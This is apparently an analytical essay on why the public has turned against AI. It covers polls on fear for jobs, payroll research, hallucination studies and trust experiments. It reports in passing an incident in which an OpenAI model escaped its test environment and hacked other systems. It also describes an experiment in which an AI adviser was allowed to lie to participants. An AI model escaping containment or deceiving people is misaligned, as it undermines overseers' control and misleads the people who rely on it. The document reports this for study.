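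The second explanation fits Altman better than it fits Anthropic. The week Altman appeared in Sydney, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. In June, Amodei returned to his earlier position. A company that only wanted to soothe investors would be unlikely to have done either. Altman's new view was convenient, but it also matched what most economists were finding, so its timing can't show why he adopted it.

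If the charge of salesmanship covers both warnings and reassurances, nothing an executive says could count against it. The executives' motives also matter less to the backlash than whether the public heard and believed the warnings.

### Fear came before most of the warnings

The 2023 warnings came during the jump in Pew's measure of concern, but chatbots were also spreading then. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported on May 17 that a majority already saw AI as a threat to civilization. That was almost two weeks before the extinction statement was released, which is evidence that the statement was not a major cause of the concern. The open letter from March could still have contributed.

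*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the letter and the statement. This suggests only that the warnings did not stir much curiosity, since people can hear a warning on the news without looking it up.

Fear of job loss is even older and already topped the list of reasons for concern in Pew's 2021 survey. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by seven points to 71%. Even if Amodei's warning, rather than layoffs or news coverage, caused the whole increase, it would account for only about a tenth of the 71%.

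Kennedy and colleagues began their June 2025 survey 12 days after Amodei's interview appeared, and found no more concern than Pew had found the previous August. The interview may have had a delayed effect, since Gallup found that opinion worsened over the following year, most of all among adults under 30, who hold many of the entry-level jobs Amodei had in mind. But about half of the rise in young adults' concern since 2024 had already happened by June 2025, so the interview can explain only the later part.

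In late June 2026, about a month after Altman's reversal, Pew found concern as high as it had ever been. This is only weak evidence that warnings were not driving the dislike, because a month is little time for reassurance to work and Amodei had already resumed his warnings. The survey was also too early to reflect any effect of Coxon's resignation and the other extinction warnings of September.

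Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't necessarily make people care much about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Experiments with warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomized experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI's threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of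 a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. Participants still worried more about present harms such as misinformation and job losses.

The second of these experiments also measured feelings toward AI, which reflect the backlash more closely than ratings of one particular risk do. The article itself gives results only for perceived risks and benefits. It therefore shows that warnings can make a catastrophe seem more plausible, but not that they make people dislike AI.

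In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how Americans respond to warnings about AI and jobs. They told randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the forecasts, taken together, raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change people's views on policy. When the researchers looked at each date separately, only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Amodei's forecast of one to five years resembles the 2026 and 2030 forecasts, which had no clear effect. People may find an early date easier to believe now, because AI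 has improved so much since 2024.

Reassurance can also reduce fear, at least about jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on employment, and their concerns fell. The first version of the study dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT, so the participants were thinking of automation in general. People may also trust research findings more than a chief executive's change of mind.

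Studies without a control group are harder to interpret. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people became more concerned after reading a story about harm from AI, especially when it featured an individual victim. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk AI poses to human existence rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among 89 people who attended a public event at Harvard. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the Harvard audience, whose average estimate was already about 50% before the event, was not representative of the general public.

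None of these studies compared a warning from an AI company with the same warning from someone else. The research firm Engagious came closer in the summer of 2026, when it played messages about AI to separate groups of conservatives and liberals, who rated them moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first round cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second round replaced the warnings with the story of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems. Many participants were horrified, and the argument became much more persuasive. These were focus groups, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

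Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar preference for concrete dangers. In October 2025 they repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers did not measure whether any message changed people's opinions of AI. Still, if executives' warnings did feed the backlash, the ones about jobs are more likely to be responsible.

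Lehane proposes that AI companies explain why the technology will be good for people and their families. Engagious also tested such a message, and participants did not believe many of its promises about longer lives, more food and a stronger economy.

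## Fear of job loss

Executives' predictions of mass unemployment reached a public that already expected AI to eliminate jobs. That expectation is one of several fears that people tend to lump together. People may fear for their own jobs, feel secure but expect the country to have fewer jobs, or expect to stay employed in work that has become harder, duller or worse paid. Polls that measure these fears separately get such different results that the headline "Americans fear AI will take their jobs" could describe a large majority or a small minority.

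### The country's jobs and one's own

Most of the pollsters in the table below appeared in earlier comparisons, but a few of the polls are new. YouGov (2026) surveyed its opt-in panel in February. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in June. The same month, Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 1,533 people who were working or wanted to work, and published the results as *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026). Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, paid for the survey.

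| Pollster | What people said | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
| Pew | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI is likely to reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| YouGov | AI will reduce the number of jobs available | No significant difference (September 2025) | 63% (February 2026) |
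| Reuters | They worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | – | 53% (June 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | They worry about losing their job or some of their hours to AI | – | 29% of all adults, about 41% of those who work (February–March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | They are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (employed people only) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
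| Ipsos | AI will replace their job (employed people only) | – | 6% (June 2026) |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected fewer jobs for people in general, and 30% of workers were concerned about their own. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at the university, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. She may be right, but the two answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the people who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would still keep theirs. The questions also cover different periods, since Pew asks about the next 20 years and workers thinking about their present job probably have a much shorter time in mind.

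Estimates of how many people fear for their own jobs range from 6% to 53%, mostly because the questions set different thresholds. Ipsos offered workers five predictions about their job, and only people who were fairly sure of losing it would choose "AI will replace my job". Quinnipiac asked about concern, which people could reasonably feel even if the risk were small. Annenberg's question also covered reduced hours, and Reuters's also covered other members of the household.

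Workers' fear for their own jobs dipped between 2023 and 2025 before rising. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 24% of workers had this fear in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Gallup's measure of whether AI does more harm than good also dipped in 2025 and then recovered. Quinnipiac's series starts in the middle of the 2023 jump in Pew's measure of concern, so it can't show whether fear for one's own job jumped at the same time.

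Most of the rise in national pessimism about jobs may have come between April and September 2025. The share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting fewer jobs rose 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while YouGov's figure barely moved between September 2025 and February 2026. This timing is only a guess, because it assumes the two pollsters were tracking the same opinion, and Quinnipiac's telephone polls are hard to compare with YouGov's opt-in panel.

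Workers' fear of losing their own jobs varies little with education or income. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, whether or not they had a four-year degree. The figure was 30% for workers with household incomes under $50,000 and 31% for those between $100,000 and $200,000. It dropped only above $200,000, to 21%. Reuters also found worry spread fairly evenly across education levels.

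Among workers in Quinnipiac's poll, 39% of women and 23% of men were concerned about their own jobs. Reuters found no such gap, perhaps because its question covered the whole household, so men's answers could include worry about their wives' jobs. Quinnipiac also found that 32% of white-collar workers and 22% of blue-collar workers feared for their own jobs, although the two groups were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs for the country (71% and 73%).

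### Work that gets worse

Workers are four times as likely to expect AI to make their job worse as to replace them. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), 12% thought AI would make some of their tasks harder and another 12% thought it would make their job less fulfilling, while 6% expected it to replace them. Another 34% expected AI to improve their job, and 34% expected no effect. Nearly half of workers with a college degree expected an improvement, compared with one in five of those who had not gone beyond high school.

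The same people were much more pessimistic about other workers. Ipsos asked which of two statements better described AI's effect on workplaces across the country, and 67% chose the one in which AI makes "the worker experience worse". But that statement mentioned both lost jobs and greater pressure to produce, so the 67% is a poor measure of either fear on its own.

Many workers also expect AI to benefit their employers more than them, a view they can hold without expecting layoffs. In an Ipsos poll, 51% of workers said business owners and executives would be the only or main beneficiaries of AI at work, 27% expected owners and workers to benefit equally, 6% expected workers to benefit more, and 14% thought nobody would benefit.

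The fear also extends to losing human contact and control at work. In a Quinnipiac poll, 80% of people said they would not be willing to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. White-collar workers, who use AI at work far more than blue-collar workers do, were more likely to say no (88% versus 81%).

There is some evidence that AI is making work more intense. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people with too much to do have the most reason to try AI. The best payroll data show no clear effect of AI on pay so far. But hourly pay in general rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose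 3.7%, and workers who feel poorer could easily blame a new technology.

### What has happened to jobs so far

National unemployment figures do not support the fear. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in July 2025. The following month, a Reuters poll found that 71% of Americans worried about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". By November 2026 the rate had fallen to 4.0%, but the public had become more pessimistic about jobs.

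Unemployment is low, but the job market is weak for anyone looking for work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell anyway because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Economists at Goldman Sachs describe the situation as "low-hire, low-fire" (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). They see no wave of AI layoffs yet, but expect AI to displace more workers after 2027.

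The most detailed evidence of an effect concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest, a decline of about 19% in the more exposed occupations relative to the others.

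Experienced workers showed no such gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%. The young workers' gap, which had been 15% a year earlier, came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people and less from dismissals. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as a helper.

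Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and exposed and unexposed jobs had started to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Critics have offered other explanations, including high interest rates, pandemic overhiring by technology companies, and remote work (Fortune, 2026). In the payroll data, the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and adjust for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

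A more serious objection is that young workers in these jobs also lost ground before generative AI chatbots existed. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) measured how far young people's employment in exposed jobs had fallen behind their employment in other jobs, then subtracted the same gap for older workers. In government records on industries, the relative decline was about 16%. When they applied the same method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years after each, they found declines of about 15% and 18%.

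Still, in the earlier episodes, exposed industries shed older workers too, and there is no sign of that in the recent decline. Meng and Chen's second source, a monthly household survey, showed a decline of about 12%, but when they combined the data differently, it fell to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the youngest workers probably have a harder time getting into exposed jobs, and that public statistics can't show whether AI is responsible.

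Studies of individual employers also disagree. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at American firms that had adopted AI, another that found no such effect in Denmark, and a third that linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Data on job advertisements fit the pessimistic view better. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that entry-level postings in the United States fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose 14.7%. But employers surveyed that spring planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, whereas the previous fall they had planned a small cut.

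In March 2026, 81% of Gen Z adults told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, more than in any other generation, but only 26% of those with jobs feared for their own. Employers dismissing few people and hiring few may also explain this gap. Both answers fit the payroll data, since the people most at risk are those looking for a first job, and only people who already had jobs were asked the second question.

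### When companies blame AI

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month nationwide. By comparison, the government's routine corrections to its job figures for September and October 2026 came to 78,000.

The count includes only companies that announced layoffs and named AI as the reason, so it misses most of the ways AI could reduce employment, such as hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman used a model that tries to capture those losses too, and put the net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. The bank sees the damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000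 more people than the normal trend would predict, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished and few graphic designers could move into them.

The count may also be too high, because companies that blame AI for layoffs can mean different things. Software may already be doing the work, the company may be betting that it soon will, or the company may need the money for something else. The software firm Intuit, which Reuters mentions among the spring's "AI-related job cuts", told staff in May 2026 that it would lay off 17% of them to streamline the business and concentrate on priorities that included its AI projects. By that account, Intuit was cutting staff partly to pay for AI, which was not necessarily doing their jobs. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies announced layoffs, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether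 or not AI was replacing the jobs.

Companies have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI. Shareholders would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak or it hired too many people. This form of AI washing is hard to prove in any one case, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without AI.

The monthly figures suggest that "AI" is an unreliable label for job cuts. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October, the fewest of the year. This 97% drop did not reflect a decline in AI's ability to replace workers, and a slightly larger share of businesses was using the technology by the fall. A few large announcements can produce a record month, and executives may have become warier of mentioning AI as its reputation fell. By October, market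 and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason companies gave most often for the year's cuts.

Whether or not these explanations were true, headlines about AI layoffs don't seem to have worsened the general view of AI that spring. The record month fell between Annenberg's two surveys, and the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not rise. This is only a rough test of the effect on opinion, and Annenberg didn't ask about personal job worry a second time, so its surveys can't show whether that rose.

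### Does fear for jobs make people dislike AI?

If expecting job losses were enough to turn people against AI, the people who expect them would be the ones who dislike it. Annenberg's summer survey compared people by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to hurt employment and jobs | Expect AI's overall impact on the US to be negative |
|---|---|---|
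| None | 58% | 54% |
| Light | 59% | 40% |
| Heavy | 57% | 29% |

All three groups were equally pessimistic about jobs, but non-users were almost twice as likely as heavy users to be pessimistic about AI as a whole. This difference must come from something other than their expectations about jobs, possibly from how much good they expect AI to do. In the late-winter survey, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected it to help medical research.

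Fear of losing one's own job is not a much better predictor of dislike of AI. In the late-winter survey, about 33% of working adults under 30 worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with about 48% of those aged 30 to 49. Yet 53% of the younger group were negative about AI's effect on the country, compared with 47% of the older group. In Quinnipiac's poll, blue-collar workers were less likely than white-collar workers to fear for their own jobs but more likely to say AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (59% to 50%). Both differences between blue-collar and white-collar workers are about as large as the margin of error for groups of this size, but they give no sign that the people who feel most threatened are the most hostile to AI.

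Comparisons between groups can hide a link between individuals. Within each of Annenberg's three groups, the people who expect job losses may well be the ones who dislike AI. That would fit Anthropic's interviews with its users, in which worry about jobs predicted a person's opinion of AI better than any other worry did. The group figures rule out job pessimism only as the explanation for the large differences between users and non-users, and between young and old workers.

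Changes over time give the strongest support for a link between fear of job loss and general concern about AI. Pew asked about both in August 2024 and again in June 2026, and McClain and Park break down the answers by age.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
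| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |

The four age groups rank in the same order by growth in pessimism about jobs as by change in general concern about AI. Gallup also found that, over a single year, the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose 13 points and the share saying AI does more harm than good rose 11 points. With only four age groups, though, the two rankings would match by chance about once in 24 tries. People aged 50 to 64 also became much less concerned about AI while slightly more of them expected job losses, so at least one other factor was lowering their concern.

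Simple self-interest does not seem to explain people's views on regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In regressions that held other traits constant, people's occupations had no significant link to whether they wanted AI regulated, while those who saw AI as a high risk were more in favor. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that concern about losing jobs is widely shared across occupations. But they measured support for rules, which many people who like AI also want, and a broad occupational category is a crude measure of how threatened a worker feels.

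In an experiment within their survey, participants chose between invented policies with randomly varied features. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference was much the same whether the policy dealt with AI in workplaces, policing or war. Reminding participants of the benefits and risks of AI at work did not make them noticeably more cautious than reminding them about AI in policing or war.

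### Experiments on the threat of automation

The older experiments mainly studied political views. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the current and future effects of automation on jobs. This convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. By contrast, Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), which surveyed a representative sample of American workers, found that the more workers feared losing their own jobs to robots or AI, the more they supported redistribution and wanted to join a union. An experiment in the same survey indicated that this fear was a cause of those preferences.

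The results may differ because Zhang's information was about workers in general, while Golin and Rauh studied workers' views of their own prospects. If so, workers' fear for their own jobs, which only a minority report, could affect politics more than the pessimism about jobs nationally that most people share. This is a guess, because the two projects also differed in wording and timing.

The main open question is whether people who become more afraid for their jobs go on to like AI less, and newer experiments have not settled it. Experiments by Menon and Zhang and by Arntz and colleagues show that information about AI or automation can raise or lower people's fear of losing their jobs, at least briefly, but they concentrated on worry and policy. Polls can't settle the question either, because whatever made young adults gloomier about jobs between 2024 and 2026 may have made them gloomier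 about AI directly.

### When dislike comes first

People who already dislike AI may expect it to destroy jobs because they dislike it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. People judge how risky something is partly by how they feel about it, so a bad overall impression raises their estimate of each danger.

Young adults' answers fit this pattern. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most negative age group, or tied for most negative, in all six areas covered: jobs, the environment, education, the accuracy of online information, privacy and children's safety. Job prospects can't explain why a 22-year-old is gloomier than a 60-year-old about AI's effect on the environment. A general dislike of AI could explain all six answers, but so could a generation's low expectations of the future, regardless of technology.

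Political attitudes also seem to affect people's forecasts for jobs nationally, but not their concern for their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but workers in the two parties were about equally concerned for their own jobs, at 24% and 26%. General dislike of AI can't explain the whole party gap on job forecasts. In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties were 16 points apart on jobs but only five points apart on AI's overall impact, so Democrats may also be expressing doubts about employers or the current government. Other polls do find a party gap in personal worry. In the June poll that Reuters reported, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared for a job in their household.

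Many people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but have not so far come to dislike it, which means dislike can't be the source of their forecast. In YouGov's February poll, 63% expected fewer jobs and 45% thought AI's effect on the economy would be mostly negative, so at least 18% of Americans expected job losses without taking a negative view of the overall economic effect. Among Annenberg's heavy users, at least 28% expected AI to hurt employment but did not expect it to hurt the country.

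## Hallucinations and other errors

Fear of job loss is mostly about the future, but anyone who uses a chatbot can run into its mistakes today. Errors could explain part of the backlash if they are common, people notice them, and noticing them lowers people's opinion of AI itself as well as of its answers. There is good evidence that AI makes errors and that the public knows it, but it is much less clear that errors make people dislike AI.

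### Why chatbots make things up

The language models behind chatbots learn statistical patterns from text. Spelling follows regular patterns, so models rarely get it wrong, but many facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from their name, and if the training text hardly ever mentioned the date, a model may produce a plausible but false one. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

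"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers, proves that the way models learn leads to factual errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. A model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it is used to sort an even mix of true and false statements, minus corrections that are small for questions like birthdays, which have one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If nothing separates true birthdays from false ones, the model sorts them wrongly half the time, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong. In practice, the training text repeats some birthdays many times. The researchers therefore expect the share of wrong answers to be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

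That result describes a model after its first stage of training. Developers then refine the model and could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that declines to answer when unsure. The people who rate answers during training add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

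Some researchers think errors can never disappear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But a model can avoid stating a falsehood by replying "I don't know." The same paper cites evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty, which suggests that developers could make them decline to answer more often.

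### What counts as a hallucination

People who complain that AI is inaccurate can mean several different things. In Pew's 2025 survey, few of the people who made this complaint mentioned mistakes made by AI itself. The table separates hallucinations from four problems that surveys often group with them.

| Problem | Example | Does someone mean to deceive? | Would a more accurate model prevent it? |
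|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A chatbot cites a journal article that doesn't exist | No | Yes |
| Deliberate misinformation | A writer uses a chatbot to invent a convincing report of a fatal train accident | Yes | No |
| Deepfake | Realistic fake images show a celebrity doing something illegal | Usually | No |
| Bias | A chatbot suggests nursing or teaching to a woman who says she likes solving problems | No | Only partly |
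| Slop | A website publishes hundreds of dull AI-written articles a day | Not necessarily | No |

Making AI more accurate helps with hallucinations but does little about people who want to deceive, and better software may make their fakes more convincing. Someone who says "you can't believe anything you see any more" could be complaining about any of the first three problems.

People also seem to react differently to different errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) showed 162 people a fictional chatbot apologizing for an invented article, a wrong reservation time and a biased career suggestion. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, but for the biased suggestion they favored one that acknowledged the hurt. They considered the invented article serious but had no clear preference among the apologies for it. The study was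 about apologies, so it can't show which error most damages opinions of AI.

### Errors that became news

The best-known hallucinations are probably invented court cases. In 2023 an American lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that cited nonexistent decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes how courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for similar filings. The courts blamed the lawyers for not checking their work and did not accept the software's error as an excuse.

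After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal rejected these arguments in 2024 and held the airline responsible. In May of that year, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza, and screenshots of the answer spread widely.

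The timing of these stories is weak evidence that they turned people against AI. The Air Canada ruling and Google's glue advice both came between Pew's surveys of August 2023 and August 2024, when concern about AI barely changed. The American lawyer's story broke during the 2023 jump in concern, so it is one of many possible contributors.

### How often models are wrong

News stories mostly cover striking mistakes and don't show how common mistakes are. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. Total scores range from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch, the company reported that only three models scored above zero,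 the highest being Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8.

Models have improved a great deal since. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' test. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the true improvement was larger than the difference between the two figures.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. A user who can't check the answers might reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

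Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, not among all responses. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. If that model answered half the questions correctly, it would give a false answer to only 2% of all the questions.

These figures probably overstate the errors that most people encounter. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on questions chosen to be difficult, without tools such as web search. But people can also get poor results from a good model. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify the conditions in medical scenarios. They did so less often than the models did on their own, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

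Reports of harm from AI are increasing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the reports cover many kinds of harm and far more people now use AI. The number of errors can rise with use even as the error rate falls.

### What people know about errors

Most Americans know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,503 US adults from May 2025, in which 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. The researchers work for Google, which sells generative AI, and for the Ad Council, which produces public service advertising.

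The researchers also asked about five kinds of mistake, and for each, a majority of respondents said AI makes it at least sometimes. The most familiar were getting facts wrong and contradicting experts, which 21% said happened often. The others were making things up, making typos and not following instructions. As with other closed questions, these figures show how widely people accept that AI makes mistakes, not how much they think about it.

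Among people with otherwise similar attitudes, those who used generative AI and those who didn't were about equally likely to expect it to make frequent mistakes. Many non-users must therefore have learned about errors from the news or other people.

Li and colleagues gave about half of their participants an everyday use of a chatbot, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and asked what could go wrong, without offering a list of problems. Hallucinations came up in 27% of the answers, and poor output, such as wordy or robotic text, in 28%. People who rely on chatbots evidently do have errors in mind. But when participants were asked earlier to explain their opinion of what AI can do, 15% mentioned hallucinations and 55% had only positive things to say. The sample was unusually favorable to AI, since 93% already used it.

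Participants thought failures by users were more likely to occur in real life than failures by the software. Everyone who read about students using a chatbot to write their essays called it very likely, but only one person said the same about a chatbot that replied with gibberish. This fits the many complaints about cheating and dependence better than it fits complaints about accuracy. Non-users more often raised concerns about how developers collect data, and one described AI as built on "the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism".

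It is less clear how many people check what AI tells them. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Yet *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The same person could belong to both groups, for example by checking legal answers but not recipes. People may also claim to be more careful than they are. About 11% of Kelley's respondents said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, a habit that misses the most plausible errors.

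### Expecting mistakes and trusting AI anyway

Kelley and colleagues also examined which attitudes go with trusting AI's results and which go with expecting frequent mistakes. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 10% of people who find AI useless trust its results, their odds are 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 21 would make the other group's odds 21 to 9, or 70%. A ratio below 1 means lower odds. The table gives each ratio with the other attitudes held constant.

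| Groups compared | Odds ratio for trusting AI's results | Odds ratio for expecting frequent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Find AI very or extremely useful, compared with not useful | 21.17 | 0.26 |
| Very or extremely excited, compared with not excited | 9.38 | 0.80 (could be chance) |
| Very or extremely concerned, compared with not concerned | 0.26 | 4.55 |
| Very familiar with generative AI, compared with unfamiliar | 2.34 | 2.64 |

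Usefulness has by far the strongest link to trust, although the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 54. People who know generative AI well are more likely to trust its results and also more likely to expect frequent mistakes. They may have learned which answers are safe to rely on.

In the survey, people concerned about AI are much more likely to expect it to make mistakes, even though unreliability might make it seem less threatening. The results can't show which attitude came first. Errors may worry people, or the affect heuristic may lead people who already dislike AI to expect more errors.

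In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser and colleagues asked 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, whether hallucinations had changed their trust in chatbots. Trust had not changed for 49% of them, had fallen a little for 20%, and had fallen a lot for 31%. Some of the last group lost their trust during the survey, after reading an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

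Others adjusted their trust to the stakes. One user trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Most participants were recruited through a university's channels and LinkedIn, so the study's percentages are only a rough guide to users in general. But they suggest that many people treat errors as a known fault of a useful tool.

### Experiments with an AI that is always wrong

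People's stated trust may differ from their behavior. In November 2026, Jones, Wong and colleagues reported four experiments with preregistered hypotheses in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

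The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

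| Experiment | Last question | Did people learn the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Adviser half right before | Adviser always wrong before |
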